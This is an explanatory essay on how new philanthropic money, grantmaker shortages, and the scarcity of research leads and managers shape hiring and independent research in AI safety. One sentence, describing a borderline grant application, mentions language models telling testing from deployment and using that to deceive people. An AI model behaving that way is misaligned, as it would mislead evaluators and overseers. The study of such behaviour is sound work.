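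Much of this money may not go to AI safety. AP's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund* (2026) quotes a blog post in which Anthropic said its fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people, and mentioned the effects of AI on jobs as one example. Global health and animal welfare charities also hope for donations from staff.

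Very little money seems to have reached alignment researchers so far. Canelakes lists $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, $200 million for AI's effects on the labour market, and $150 million for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits to help them use AI. The first recipients of the $50 million included a food bank and a winter shelter. The closest to AI safety is $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards and could not offer the engineer a research post. Employees were able to sell up to $6 billion of shares in February, so some may have made unreported donations to safety groups.

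The expectation of money can still change what funders do now. If large donors are about to arrive, a donation this year may pay for something that nobody else will fund yet, whereas the same donation in 2028 may have to compete with billions of dollars from others. Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity, decided to give earlier for this reason. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in a July discussion reported by KSL that the organisation might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to the expected money. Most of the extra money that safety groups received in 2026 therefore came from the older fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, though the couple were also early investors in Anthropic.

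Nonprofit founders who start hiring because of the pledges would take some of the same risk as FTX's grantees. Anthropic's share price could fall by half, or one of its founders could choose another cause, and a nonprofit that had already doubled its staff would have to lay people off. Grantees probably won't have to return Anthropic employees' donations as the proceeds of fraud, because the company has real customers and revenue.

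### Chuzeville's scenario

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, July 2026) tries to estimate how much of this new wealth could reach AI safety and how much of it the field could use well. The model starts with the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI ($221.5 billion) and the wealth of Anthropic's founders ($78.3 billion). For each, it estimates how much the owners can turn into cash, how much they will pass to a charitable body, how much that body will pay out each year, and what share will go to AI safety in a strict sense.

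In the central case, AI safety funding rises from $0.22 billion in 2025 to $0.41 billion in 2027. In 2028, when both fortunes become available, donors offer $6.84 billion, and they offer about that much every year until 2035. But Chuzeville estimates that the field could use only $0.92 billion well in 2028, or 13% of the offer. Unused money builds up to about $20 billion by the end of 2032, and in 2033 the field becomes able to use the whole amount.

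Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and almost everything in it after 2025 is an assumption. The results depend on what donors choose to do. The OpenAI Foundation's fortune is nearly three times as large as the founders', but the founders provide more money each year, $3.68 billion against $3.17 billion. In the model, 4.7% of the founders' wealth therefore reaches AI safety each year, compared with 1.4% of the foundation's. Nobody knows either percentage, since the founders have not chosen their causes.

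The listing has made one of the inputs out of date. At $83 a share, the founders' pledges are worth $112 billion instead of $78.3 billion. If the same percentage reached AI safety, the founders would give about $5.3 billion a year and the total on offer would be about $8.4 billion. The field could still use only $0.92 billion in 2028, so the whole increase would go unused.

The result depends most on absorptive capacity, and the post does not explain where its figure of $0.92 billion comes from. The result also depends on how fast capacity grows afterwards. In the model, capacity reaches $14.86 billion by 2035, which requires average growth of about 49% a year, about twice the 25% a year at which the field was growing by Kidd's figure. The table below starts from Chuzeville's figures for 2028, holds the money on offer at $6.84 billion a year throughout, and varies only the growth rate of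 capacity.

| Annual growth in capacity | First year the field can use all the money | Total unused before then |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2037 | $38 billion |
| 50% | 2033 | $22 billion |
| 100% | 2031 | $14 billion |

The starting capacity matters as much. If the field could use $2 billion in 2028 and that capacity then grew by 50% a year, a total of about $11 billion would go unused, half as much as in the middle row.

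Chuzeville's projection of $0.92 billion for 2028 may be too low. Coefficient Giving alone forecast commitments of over $1 billion for 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Coefficient Giving's includes security and fieldbuilding, and it can commit money in one year that the recipient spends over several. Its total for 2025, $351 million, was already larger than Chuzeville's for the entire field. But its commitments were also forecast to grow faster, nearly tripling in one year, while Chuzeville projects that the field's capacity will grow about fourfold in three. It will take years to learn whether the field is using all that money well.

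Capacity also depends on what the money buys. At $250,000 per researcher, $6.84 billion would pay for about 27,000 people, roughly 25 times the total in the 2025 field count. No plausible supply of research leads could supervise them by 2028. But if each researcher also used about $600,000 worth of AI agents a year, as the median OpenAI researcher does, the same money would pay for only about 8,000. A funder could therefore spend several times as much on alignment research without finding several times as many supervisors. This would help people who already have posts but would not necessarily create one for the engineer.

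### Who will give it out

Funding also depends on grantmakers to decide where the money goes. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts only a few dozen AI safety grantmakers worldwide and finds that they are hard to recruit and often quite junior. It draws on Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, who estimated in March 2026 that there were 30 to 60 full-time equivalents. He spent about twenty minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it.

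If each grantmaker can give out $30 million a year, distributing $6.84 billion would require 228 grantmakers. At $100 million each, it would require about 68. Grantmakers can reach $100 million more easily by making very large grants to established organisations, so a shortage of grantmakers again disadvantages small groups and individuals. Grantmaking also needs some of the same people as research. Hazell thought it suited people with broad knowledge of AI safety and good judgement about others, and some of them could have been research leads.

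Funders could partly avoid this by using working researchers part-time, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does. In *podcast austin and oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oli argues that full-time grantmakers get worse at the job because they no longer do the work they are judging. If so, part-time grantmakers might choose better as well as being easier to find. But a research lead who spends a day a week on proposals has one less day for junior researchers.

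Other proposals from 2026 would reduce the amount of review each grant needs:

- A prize pays whoever reaches a stated goal, so the funder does not have to predict who will succeed. In the Ansari XPRIZE for private spaceflight, 26 teams spent over $100 million pursuing a $10 million prize.
- Bounties work similarly for smaller results, such as $50,000 to $500,000 for reproducing the main claim of a paper.
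- In an advance market commitment, donors promise to help pay for a product that meets a specification. Governments and the Gates Foundation used one worth $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines, and supporters have suggested the same for tools to audit AI systems.
- A funder can divide its money among specialists who each make small grants in a field they know, without central approval.
- Standard terms let a funder make many similar decisions quickly. Y Combinator, which invests in new companies, offers every company it accepts the same $500,000 deal.

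Prizes and advance commitments work best when anyone can check whether the winner has succeeded. Judges can see whether a spacecraft has reached space twice in two weeks, but a training method that seems to make today's models honest may fail on a more capable one, and the judges may not find out until long after they have paid. Prizes also pay only at the end, so an engineer without savings can't work for a year on the chance of winning one. They don't provide any supervision during the work either.

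Giving out money with little review could also damage the field's judgement. A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post imagined a government putting $100 billion into alignment. They predicted that most of it would go to projects that were only nominally about alignment, and that the people running them would soon outnumber everyone else and decide which research counted as good. Another participant replied that even a very wasteful system produces more than a few hobbyists do, and that alignment had fewer researchers than linguistics. The first participant's objection is much stronger against $100 billion than against a few hundred small grants, especially if the funder checks the results before renewing a grant.

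Standard terms for small groups seem the most useful of these ideas for people established teams have turned away. A funder could offer Hobbhahn's starter package to any group with a credible lead and a reasonable plan, and spend its scarce review time deciding which groups to renew. Paying five people to work together would then be as easy as paying them separately, and the engineer would have somebody to ask where the test questions came from.

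## How a field can reject hundreds and still be short of people

Directors of AI safety organisations often complain that they cannot find the right people, while applicants complain that the same organisations reject excellent candidates. Both can be true. Suppose a field has 20 research leads who can each supervise four juniors, money for 120 junior salaries, and 400 qualified applicants. The field can hire only 80 juniors, which leaves 40 salaries unspent. It turns away the other 320 applicants, who could easily include the engineer from the earlier example.

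Another lead would create four places. Another qualified applicant would just be rejected, and money for another salary would go unspent, like the money for the other 40 salaries.

Economists call the gain from one more unit of an input its shadow price. In this example, the shadow price of a lead is four places, and the shadow price of a salary or an applicant is zero. These values change as the field does:

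| Leads | Salaries | Qualified applicants | Hired | Gain from one more lead | Gain from one more salary | Gain from one more applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 400 | 80 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 120 | 400 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 120 | 400 | 120 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 120 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With 30 leads, places and salaries run out at the same time, so adding only a lead or only a salary doesn't help. Adding one lead and four salaries would create four places. With 40 leads, the field is short of money. Employers turn away at least 280 qualified people in each of the first three rows, so you can't tell from the number of rejections what the field is short of.

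If another applicant adds nothing to the established teams, they lose nothing when the engineer works independently, which supports the overflow argument. But if someone who could supervise four juniors chooses to work alone, the teams can hire four fewer juniors. Advice to join an established team may therefore be right for a potential lead but useless to the engineer.

### When one input can replace another

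Real teams are more flexible than this. A lead can take a fifth junior and give each junior less attention. Suppose a junior produces 10 units of useful research a year when the lead has four juniors, and 9 units when the lead has five. With 20 leads, 80 juniors produce 800 units and 100 juniors produce 900, so the extra 20 juniors add only 5 units each. If the field then finds five more leads, each lead has four juniors again and the total rises to 1,000, a gain of 20 units per new lead even if the new leads do no research themselves.

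Now suppose an extra lead adds as much value as four extra juniors. If a lead costs five times as much as a junior, a funder would do better to pay for juniors, even though everyone agrees that leads are scarcer. The funder therefore has to know what leads and juniors cost, as well as what they add, to judge which shortage matters most.

Money can also relieve some of the shortage of leads. Suppose the field in the first example could hire leads from other industries by paying each as much as four juniors. The 40 unspent junior salaries would pay for five leads and the 20 juniors they could supervise. Each additional junior salary would then add half a junior place on average, instead of none.

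Some of the rejected applicants might also be able to lead. Hobbhahn claimed in 2023 to know many people without leadership experience who could run a research agenda for three to ten people, although they would make many mistakes early on. If eight of the 320 rejected applicants (one in forty) could each supervise four others for a junior's salary, the field could employ those eight and 32 more, which would use all the spare money. It is uncertain whether even that many are ready, since learning to choose good research directions usually takes years.

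A recruiter for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute once made a similar point about money. If the institute offers $50,000 a year for a world-class researcher and nobody suitable accepts, it could describe itself as short of talent or short of money. Its researchers had earned no more than that until the year before. The recruiter was having more trouble finding excellent mathematicians than raising funds, but thought that more money would make them much easier to find. The institute could pay for seminars at Berkeley and Stanford, or for researchers who understood the technical work and spent much of their time recruiting. It could start such programmes only if it could count on money to continue them and to hire the people recruited through them.

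A team's budget can therefore look adequate when it isn't. A director who has $250,000 and one vacancy needs no more money to fill it, unless the only suitable candidates would need a year of training first. In that case, the director also needs a second year's salary and someone to train them. The recruiter's argument is weaker when the missing skill takes five or ten years to acquire, because a bigger training budget this year won't produce many experienced leads by next year.

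In an online discussion of whether alignment was short of money, one participant objected to the idea that a single resource limits the field. The slowest machine in a factory can limit the output of the whole line, the participant argued, but in AI safety more money and more talent both lead to more work. Funders also choose how much to spend on training and how much on research, so they should already have moved money to wherever it does the most good. The participant therefore expected the gains from extra money and extra talent to be fairly close, and wanted evidence from anyone who said that one was "definitely" scarcer.

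Another participant replied that the same mathematics applies to both cases. An input can be much more valuable than the others without being the only one that matters. Funders also cannot correct an imbalance immediately, especially when they have too few staff to review proposals. If a donor doubles the money in January but leads take five years to develop, they may stay unusually valuable for most of that time.

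### When a few people do most of the valuable work

The examples so far treat all qualified people as equally good. But some people in the field think a few researchers produce most of the value. If they're right, a team can badly need one exceptional hire and have little use for fifty adequate ones.

Suppose that the best of 1,000 qualified applicants would produce 100 units of useful research a year, the second best would produce 50, and the person ranked *r* would produce 100/*r*. The top fifty would produce about 450 units in total. The next fifty would add about 69, less than the best person alone, and would need twelve or thirteen leads to supervise them. An employer that had hired the top fifty would gain 100 units from another person as good as the best, but only about 2 from the next applicant on the list. It could truthfully say that it was short of talent while rejecting 950 qualified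 people.

Hobbhahn had heard this argument used to defend keeping the field small, and replied in part that it is hard to predict who will have the most impact. If employers in the example chose fifty people at random, they would have a 5% chance of hiring the best one and could expect about 37 units of research instead of 450. Hiring a hundred would double that chance. Real employers choose better than this, but they make mistakes, and each additional person they try gives them another chance to find someone exceptional.

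A participant in the same online discussion guessed that it takes at least five years, and perhaps ten, for someone to emerge as one of the field's twenty best researchers, while funders usually paid for only one or two years. To find more of them, funders would have to support many candidates for much longer, and most would turn out to be good but not exceptional. A shortage of exceptional people could therefore result partly from a shortage of money. The participant thought that giving two grantmaking funds ten times as much money would change the field dramatically, but that making MATS ten times bigger would not.

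Another participant suggested that employers offer paid work trials of one or two months to find good researchers with unimpressive CVs. Short trials would find some of these people, but they would miss many others if research ability takes five years to show.

A grant for a year of independent research also serves as a trial, and it doesn't require a team to create a position. But it tests whether someone can do well without a supervisor, so it is better at identifying people who need little guidance. Someone who would become outstanding after two years with a good lead may produce very little alone, and the funder could wrongly conclude that they have no promise.

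Hobbhahn also argued that the most productive people achieve more with a team around them. Soares guessed that good support could make an original researcher about twice as fast. In the example, the people ranked 51st to 54th would produce about 8 units in total if they worked separately, but they would add 100 if they supported the best researcher and doubled that person's output. Working alone could therefore waste most of what researchers like these could contribute, provided the outstanding researcher wants a team and has time to run one.

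Hobbhahn also replied that even if few people can contribute, the 100 to 500 then working on alignment were probably still too few for such a large problem. He added that unequal ability does not justify any particular cutoff, since someone could use the same argument to stop at 500 people, 10,000 or a million.

In this example, expanding from 50 people to 100 adds about 69 units, as does expanding from 100 to 200 or from 200 to 400. But each doubling requires twice as many new salaries and leads as the one before. The person ranked 400th adds a quarter of a unit, so hiring them is a mistake if supervising them reduces their supervisor's output by more than that. The right size therefore depends on how much money and supervision the next person requires, which the distribution of ability does not determine.

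### The three types in the 2024 MATS study

The study that yams, Jones and colleagues did for MATS in 2024 shows how a field can attract a lot of people with the wrong mix of skills. They began it partly to check the common claim that AI safety was mainly short of research leadership. From their 31 anonymous interviews, they described three types of people:

- Connectors develop new ways of understanding the problem and turn them into research agendas. They can take years to become useful.
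- Iterators run experiments quickly, learn from the results and choose the next experiment.
- Amplifiers know enough about research to follow it, but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating.

Most people combine these strengths, and the types overlap more as people gain experience. Employers' preferences depended on the size and kind of organisation:

| Where people work | Most wanted | Next most wanted |
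|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The smallest organisations had little need for amplifiers because they were generally short of money and their founders could manage a handful of people. Mid-sized organisations, with about twenty staff, needed somebody to manage people and projects but usually had enough ideas already. The study therefore found that the claim about research leadership was only partly right and applied mostly to mid-sized organisations.

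Few organisations wanted more connectors, although many would have hired an experienced one with a record of good ideas. Yet many aspiring connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes. So in 2024, some of the surplus applicants wanted to pursue their own ideas, while employers wanted people to test ideas the organisations already had.

This mismatch matters for personal grants because independent research appeals to people who want to choose their own direction. Funders of independent researchers told MATS that they saw plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few established research directions and fewer speculative new agendas. So an aspiring connector whom employers rejected for lacking a track record could face the same objection from a funder. The engineer, who wants to continue a mentor's project, is closer to what the funders wanted.

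A reader of the study objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A small organisation usually forms around its founder's ideas, so it has no opening for another founder, even if the field would benefit from ten more. The MATS team had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organisations. The study's findings are good evidence of who could get a job in 2024, but much weaker evidence of who would have been most useful.

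Another reader worried about diminishing returns, because if a hundred people already work on interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models, they have probably done the easiest experiments. yams replied that several interviewees wanted something like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. yams thought each of the interviewees' research agendas could probably use more than a hundred iterators if there were enough managers and, less importantly, enough money.

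These ratios resemble the example at the start of this section. By yams's estimate, one new manager allowed a team to hire five to ten more iterators, so a team could need ten times as many iterators as managers and still gain more from finding the next manager. Someone on Anthropic's interpretability team also commented that managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire, and that its growth was likely to depend on finding them. The posts were hard to fill because candidates needed both experience managing people in research or engineering and enthusiasm for the team's agenda.

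### Who is scarce in 2026

Employers still wanted iterators when MATS repeated the exercise at the end of 2025, but they were less sure that the demand would last. Most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more everyday experimental work. In a later discussion, Teichman said that AI companies were looking for people who were both connectors and iterators, or at least for iterators with exceptional research taste.

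AI agents have since taken over many shorter research tasks at OpenAI, which makes it more believable that demand will fall for people who mainly run experiments. It is less clear that inexperienced people with big ideas will benefit. Agents could let a good connector test an idea in a week instead of three months, but testing many bad ideas quickly doesn't help much.

Demand for amplifiers has lasted longer. About eighteen months after the 2024 study, Kidd said on the podcast Into AI Safety that they were the low-hanging fruit of efforts to build the field. MATS's own research managers are amplifiers. In its *Research Manager* advertisement, MATS says they help fellows stay productive and improve as researchers, and take projects from conception to completion. It invites applications from experienced team managers, coaches, and product or project managers from engineering companies.

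Senior managers also seem scarce. After speaking to Kidd in January 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote that someone who had managed and expanded a team of more than 30 people could make a big difference at a leading safety organisation, even without much direct experience of AI. It also called for more founders and mid-career professionals. The evidence that founders are scarce is weaker. The spring 2026 review of hiring found only anecdotes and general reasoning to support the claim, and it found no programme for founders that had published evidence of a shortage.

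Management and operations jobs can attract hundreds of applicants even when the employer is struggling to find anyone suitable. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for AI safety, reported in 2026 that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while vacancies outside research often attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the main requirements. They based this on their own experience and on anecdotes from other organisations, and they were launching a training programme for non-research roles. Even so, their account fits the overflow argument much better for researchers than for managers.

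In other interviews in 2026, senior staff at a handful of organisations disagreed about whether a research manager needs a research background. One thought even a strong project manager would struggle without one, while another thought a newcomer could learn the necessary context in weeks. At one organisation, researchers had become managers out of duty and were learning to manage through courses and AI tools. A leader at another organisation said hiring was not one of its main problems, because a personal referral had recently solved its difficulty in operations.

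These differences may reflect how employers search. Most of the organisations found people through personal connections. A director who knows a good manager looking for work can fill the role quickly, while one without such a contact may advertise for months. That director may also overlook a capable manager from a hospital or a government department because the experience is hard to assess. Some of the shortage could therefore come from employers failing to find or recognise suitable candidates.

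METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, has plenty of money but is short of researchers. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the problem was talent rather than funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. That would cover a year's pay at the highest advertised salary for about 140 people, four times its existing staff, although METR also has to pay for computing and may spend the money over several years.

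Low pay is therefore an unlikely explanation for METR's difficulty, though it was a plausible one for the $50,000 researcher. The hiring bar could still be part of it, because METR's work is demanding. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information about how the companies used them (*Progress Report*, 2026). A careless researcher could damage both the findings and the companies' willingness to give access. METR may be right to leave a post empty rather than hire the engineer, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing how close the rejected candidates came and how long they would have taken to become useful.

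METR may also be looking for people outside the surplus of trained AI safety researchers. One employee wrote that only two or three of its staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. A critic recognised about half the staff list as people who had been around the field for four to eight years, either working on projects or looking for them. Both could be right, since someone can spend years around the field without a full-time job in it. If METR mostly hires such people, some of its recruits could be former independent researchers, but the exchange doesn't show how many.

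### The survey of leaders in February 2026

By early 2026, many prominent people in the field were saying that talent was its main constraint. In February, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting about risks to humanity's survival, surveyed people who were due to attend and published the 59 responses they had permission to share. Their summary, mostly written by an AI model and then checked by the organisers, listed as one area of broad agreement that talent, not funding, was the field's binding constraint.

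That statement came from common themes in the attendees' memos, not from a survey question. The organisers did not report how many memos made or disputed the claim, so it can't be attributed to all 59 leaders. The survey questions covered the risk of human extinction or disempowerment, when AI would be able to do most jobs, and which risks and kinds of work should get more resources.

The answers to the last of these suggest that many attendees did not mainly want more technical researchers. When asked to choose up to three areas that should get significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen. Advocacy and policy were among the most popular choices. Some who wrote that talent was scarce may therefore have meant lobbyists, communicators or managers, and a field can be short of those while having a large surplus of alignment researchers.

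Critics objected to how the organisers had chosen the attendees. One argued that they came largely from one intellectual cluster, which the critic guessed represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and risks to humanity's survival. The same critic said the organisers had encouraged attendees to read influential memos before asking for their opinions. Another critic was more concerned that the results combined the views of a few real intellectual leaders with those of many less influential people.

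An organiser accepted that the guests were selected for their concern about these risks, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic feared, because many people had probably answered before reading them and attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent. These exchanges were mainly about opinions on risk and priorities. For the claim about talent, a more serious problem may be that people whose projects had closed for lack of money were less likely to be invited as leaders. The attendees' view is useful evidence about established organisations, but provides little evidence about whether small groups and individuals could get funding.

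## Who works independently, and what else they could have done

The overflow argument's third premise is that people turned away by established teams have no better use of their time than independent research. Defenders of independent work sometimes go further and say that these researchers had no choice. To check this, someone would have to ask them whether they applied to established teams, whether they declined any offers, and whether they took a job when one came up later.

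Suppose a fund asked these questions of 100 people whose research it had paid for. If 70 had applied widely, received no offers and joined a team within two years, the argument would describe most of them well. If 70 had instead never applied or had declined a job, most would have been working alone by choice, and more jobs on safety teams would have changed little. No funder or fellowship appears to have published such answers. Existing surveys record what people were doing, but not what else they could have done.

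### Where fellowship graduates go

In 2024 MATS surveyed participants in its first four programmes, which ran up to the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. About 35 of the respondents had a job or internship in alignment or AI control, and about 21 (29%) did alignment research independently.

About 39 respondents had got past the first round of interviews for at least one job since MATS, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. The other 33 had either never applied or been rejected in or before the first round, and the published results don't separate these groups. Even if all 21 independent researchers were among those 33, it would be unclear whether employers had rejected them.

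One survey respondent had spent years applying for any AI safety job that fitted their constraints, and found short-term grants too stressful. Another had about ten project ideas to pursue independently and did not mention looking for a job. A third called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Across all respondents, 46% wanted more connections to research collaborators and 39% wanted job recommendations.

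The 2025 survey by MATS is less useful here because it does not report how many alumni worked independently, and its figures on employers conflict. The table shows at least 83% of every cohort at AI safety organisations, while the summary gives a range that starts at 50%. The share of respondents who had received funding after the programme fell from about 18 of 20 in the fourth and fifth cohorts to about 16 of 63 in the seventh and eighth.

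This may mean that fewer graduates now live on personal grants, although the later cohorts had also had less time to get one. According to an earlier version of MATS's *Program Overview*, participants who wanted a four-month extension used to need money from the Long-Term Future Fund or another funder. MATS now gives over 80% of fellows a further 6 to 12 months, with a mentor and $7,680 a month. If the engineer in the earlier example had finished MATS in late 2026, they would probably have received this extension before needing a personal grant.

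Clay's records of other fellowships also leave out independent researchers, but they show that 7% of MATS alumni did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 20% of alumni of ERA, another research fellowship. The latest retention figure from MATS, 75% of those who took part before 2026, doesn't separate people with an employer from people on grants either.

### Reasons for choosing to work alone

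Some people, such as Wentworth, want to pursue an idea that no team is working on. They could perhaps get a job if they agreed to work on somebody else's idea, so whether they had a choice depends on how much they care about their own. To capture this, a survey should cover not only whether they received an offer but also whether they would have accepted a job on a different research agenda.

Others object to working for AI companies. The critic who hires for Lightcone argued that these companies have pressured many safety researchers to understate how difficult and dangerous AI is. Someone who agrees might turn down Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but those three employed only 85 of the roughly 620 technical researchers in the 2025 field count. This objection alone therefore doesn't rule out most employers, though the companies' share of jobs may well have grown since.

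Location can rule out many jobs. One reader of Hobbhahn's 2023 post pointed out that many people live in countries with no AI safety organisation and can't or don't want to move. Some of them have no choice but to work alone. They would benefit from remote jobs, such as those advertised in 2025 by Timaeus, a small alignment nonprofit, but not from another job in San Francisco.

Some independent researchers already have a job. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a post by the Long-Term Future Fund, describes fictionalised applications based on ones the fund narrowly accepted or rejected. In one, a person with a full-time industry job asks for $6,000 to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with short programs that people can read. This applicant does not need a position on a safety team or a grant that covers a year's salary.

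### What became of singular learning theory

In 2023, Hobbhahn named two lines of research that seemed promising enough to deserve more than $500,000 each for a year. One was Jesse Hoogland's work on singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn.

Training adjusts a network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its error. The theory treats a trained network as simple if many small changes to its parameters leave the error almost the same, and as complex if nearly every change makes the error worse. Researchers estimate this complexity by making a series of small, partly random changes to the parameters, keeping them near their trained values, and recording the error.

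The month after Hobbhahn's post, Timaeus started work on this theory with four people. By early 2025, Timaeus had found that small language models learn in distinct stages, and that the complexity measure could show where one stage ended even when the error did not. In another experiment, some networks first learned a general method for a set of regression problems and later switched to memorising the problems in their training data. The theory explained the switch as a trade-off in which memorising reduced the error but required a more complex network. Timaeus had also got the measurements to work on models with billions of parameters, but had not yet shown that any of this work made a model safer.

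In June 2026 the researchers at Timaeus joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to form a much larger nonprofit. It launched as Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*) and later changed its name to Resolution.

| Date | Organisation | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Timaeus | 4 | $145,000 |
| Early 2025 | Timaeus | 8, soon up to 12 | About $2.5 million for the year |
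| June 2026 | Resolution | Aims for 40 to 80 within two years | Hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million |
| Later in 2026 | Resolution | Hiring | $160 million grant |

The final row comes from Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

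Timaeus's work is a good example of research that deserved support although no established team had a place for it. It is weaker evidence for working alone, because Hoogland had expert colleagues from the start. Timaeus launched with Daniel Murfet, a University of Melbourne mathematician who specialises in singular learning theory, as research director. Hoogland himself had a master's degree in physics and had already co-founded a health technology company. Timaeus told MATS in a 2024 survey that something like its research agenda would probably have existed without the programme, but that MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year.

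Timaeus also gave back some of the supervision it had used. It advertised for a research lead, researchers and engineers in 2025, and MATS's *Jesse Hoogland* page now lists him as a mentor. Newcomers may find it harder to join its successor, Resolution, which does not currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring and acknowledges that this may reduce their opportunities.

Hobbhahn picked the example before anyone knew how it would turn out, which makes it more convincing than a success story chosen afterwards. But EA Funds, the grantmaking body that housed the Long-Term Future Fund, expects most early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing and a few large successes to justify the rest. And a $160 million grant shows that a funder has great confidence in Resolution, but not that Resolution's research will work.

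### Grants are scarce too

A person whom every team has rejected still needs funding to become a full-time independent researcher. In 2023, a reader of Hobbhahn's post reported that fewer than half of that round's MATS participants had received funding for independent research. Another reader replied that this was not necessarily bad, since junior researchers find it very hard to do good work alone.

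The Long-Term Future Fund's examples of borderline applications give an idea of its standard for funding. One applicant asks for $60,000 to spend six months studying whether language models can tell testing from deployment, and how that ability might help them deceive people. The applicant has published in major machine-learning venues and expanded a technical volunteering programme from 20 people to more than 150. If that application was borderline, the engineer, with one good fellowship project, might well have been rejected.

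Many people would not apply even if they were likely to succeed. Hobbhahn argued that almost nobody with a family or an established career will take the risk of independent research. Hobbhahn had not looked at gender differences in detail, but in his experience women were also less willing to do it than men. Six months' pay may suit a recent graduate with few expenses, but a parent with a mortgage needs to know whether they will have an income after that.

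Independent researchers are an unrepresentative sample of the people whom teams reject. Suppose teams turn away 100 people, of whom 40 are willing to live on a short grant and 18 get one. If those 18 do excellent work, the other 82 might still have done badly, since a funder picked the most promising applicants. If the 18 struggle, someone who never applied for a grant, such as an experienced engineer with two children, might still have done well in a team with a manager.

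Personal grants can be limited for reasons unrelated to the quality of applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund announced in 2026 that it was closing, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $42,000 each. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its head explained that the managers had other valuable work to do and that more funders had entered the field. There was also a legal reason, as grants to individuals were among those that took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. The fund's head had increasingly avoided grants that would be difficult for the charity.

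Individuals can still apply elsewhere. The old managers will distribute about three quarters of the remaining $3.7 million, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders consider the same applications. Its first round is expected to give out $15 million to $25 million. The rest of the $3.7 million goes to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds set up with full-time staff to make small, early grants quickly. The new fund started with about $1 million, enough for roughly 24 grants of the old fund's average size, and is trying to raise more.

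The Long-Term Future Fund's managers must have considered what independent researchers would do without a grant. In a discussion of the fund's 2023 grants, one manager said they had made rough cost-benefit estimates for independent researchers as a group, and such estimates need some assumption about the alternative. But the fund's borderline examples describe only each applicant's record and project, not other job offers.

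MATS may soon have better data. In August 2026 it opened applications for a Residency that pays experienced researchers $155,000 to $285,000 a year to pursue their own research for 6 to 24 months. The Residency is partly aimed at MATS alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab", the kind of people the overflow argument describes. Residents choose their own research but have an employer, colleagues and an office, so they avoid some of the worst features of working alone. The Residency has at most 30 places a year and is not for people new to research.

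The MATS application form asks what candidates would do if they did not get a place. Applications closed at the end of October, so MATS has the first answers and could publish a summary. Candidates may not answer frankly, since someone with an offer from Anthropic might worry that mentioning it would hurt their chances. MATS could check by asking unsuccessful candidates a year later what they actually did.

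### What else a rejected candidate could do

These options differ in what they require from the field as well as from the candidate. The table compares how much each uses scarce mentors, grant reviewers and money with what it might add to the supply of research leads. The amounts for independent research and a doctorate come from the Long-Term Future Fund's borderline examples.

| Option | Mentors' time | Grant review | Money from AI safety funders | Effect on future research leads |
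|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research | Little or none | One application per person | About $60,000 for six months | Uncertain, because nobody trains the researcher |
| New organisation | Needs someone who can lead | Often long | $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, in Hobbhahn's proposal | Large if it succeeds |
| Doctorate | A professor's, often from outside the field | Little if the university pays | Up to about $175,000 for three years | Good, but slow |
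| Research management | Some at first, then frees leads' time | None for the individual | A salary | Lets existing leads train more people |
| Ordinary job while reapplying | None | None | None | Builds engineering or management skills |
| Work on AI capabilities | None from safety teams | None | None | Some, if the person later moves to safety |

Academia has some advantages over a personal grant. At the rates in the table, three years of doctoral research costs about $58,000 a year, roughly half as much as independent research, and the student has a supervisor. The supervisor often would not otherwise be training alignment researchers, so the student doesn't take a place from another newcomer. One MATS participant returned to a doctorate at Imperial College London and tried to turn an idea from the programme into a thesis project. Universities can also supply experienced leads such as Murfet,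 who gave up a tenured position to work on alignment.

EA Funds worries that applicants who can't get money quickly may choose a doctorate or a secure job to pay the bills, even if their project would have done more good. A doctorate is also slow. Resolution's founders think superintelligence could arrive in the next few years, in which case a student who starts in 2027 might finish too late to help. A doctorate should be much more attractive to someone who thinks superintelligence is fifteen years away.

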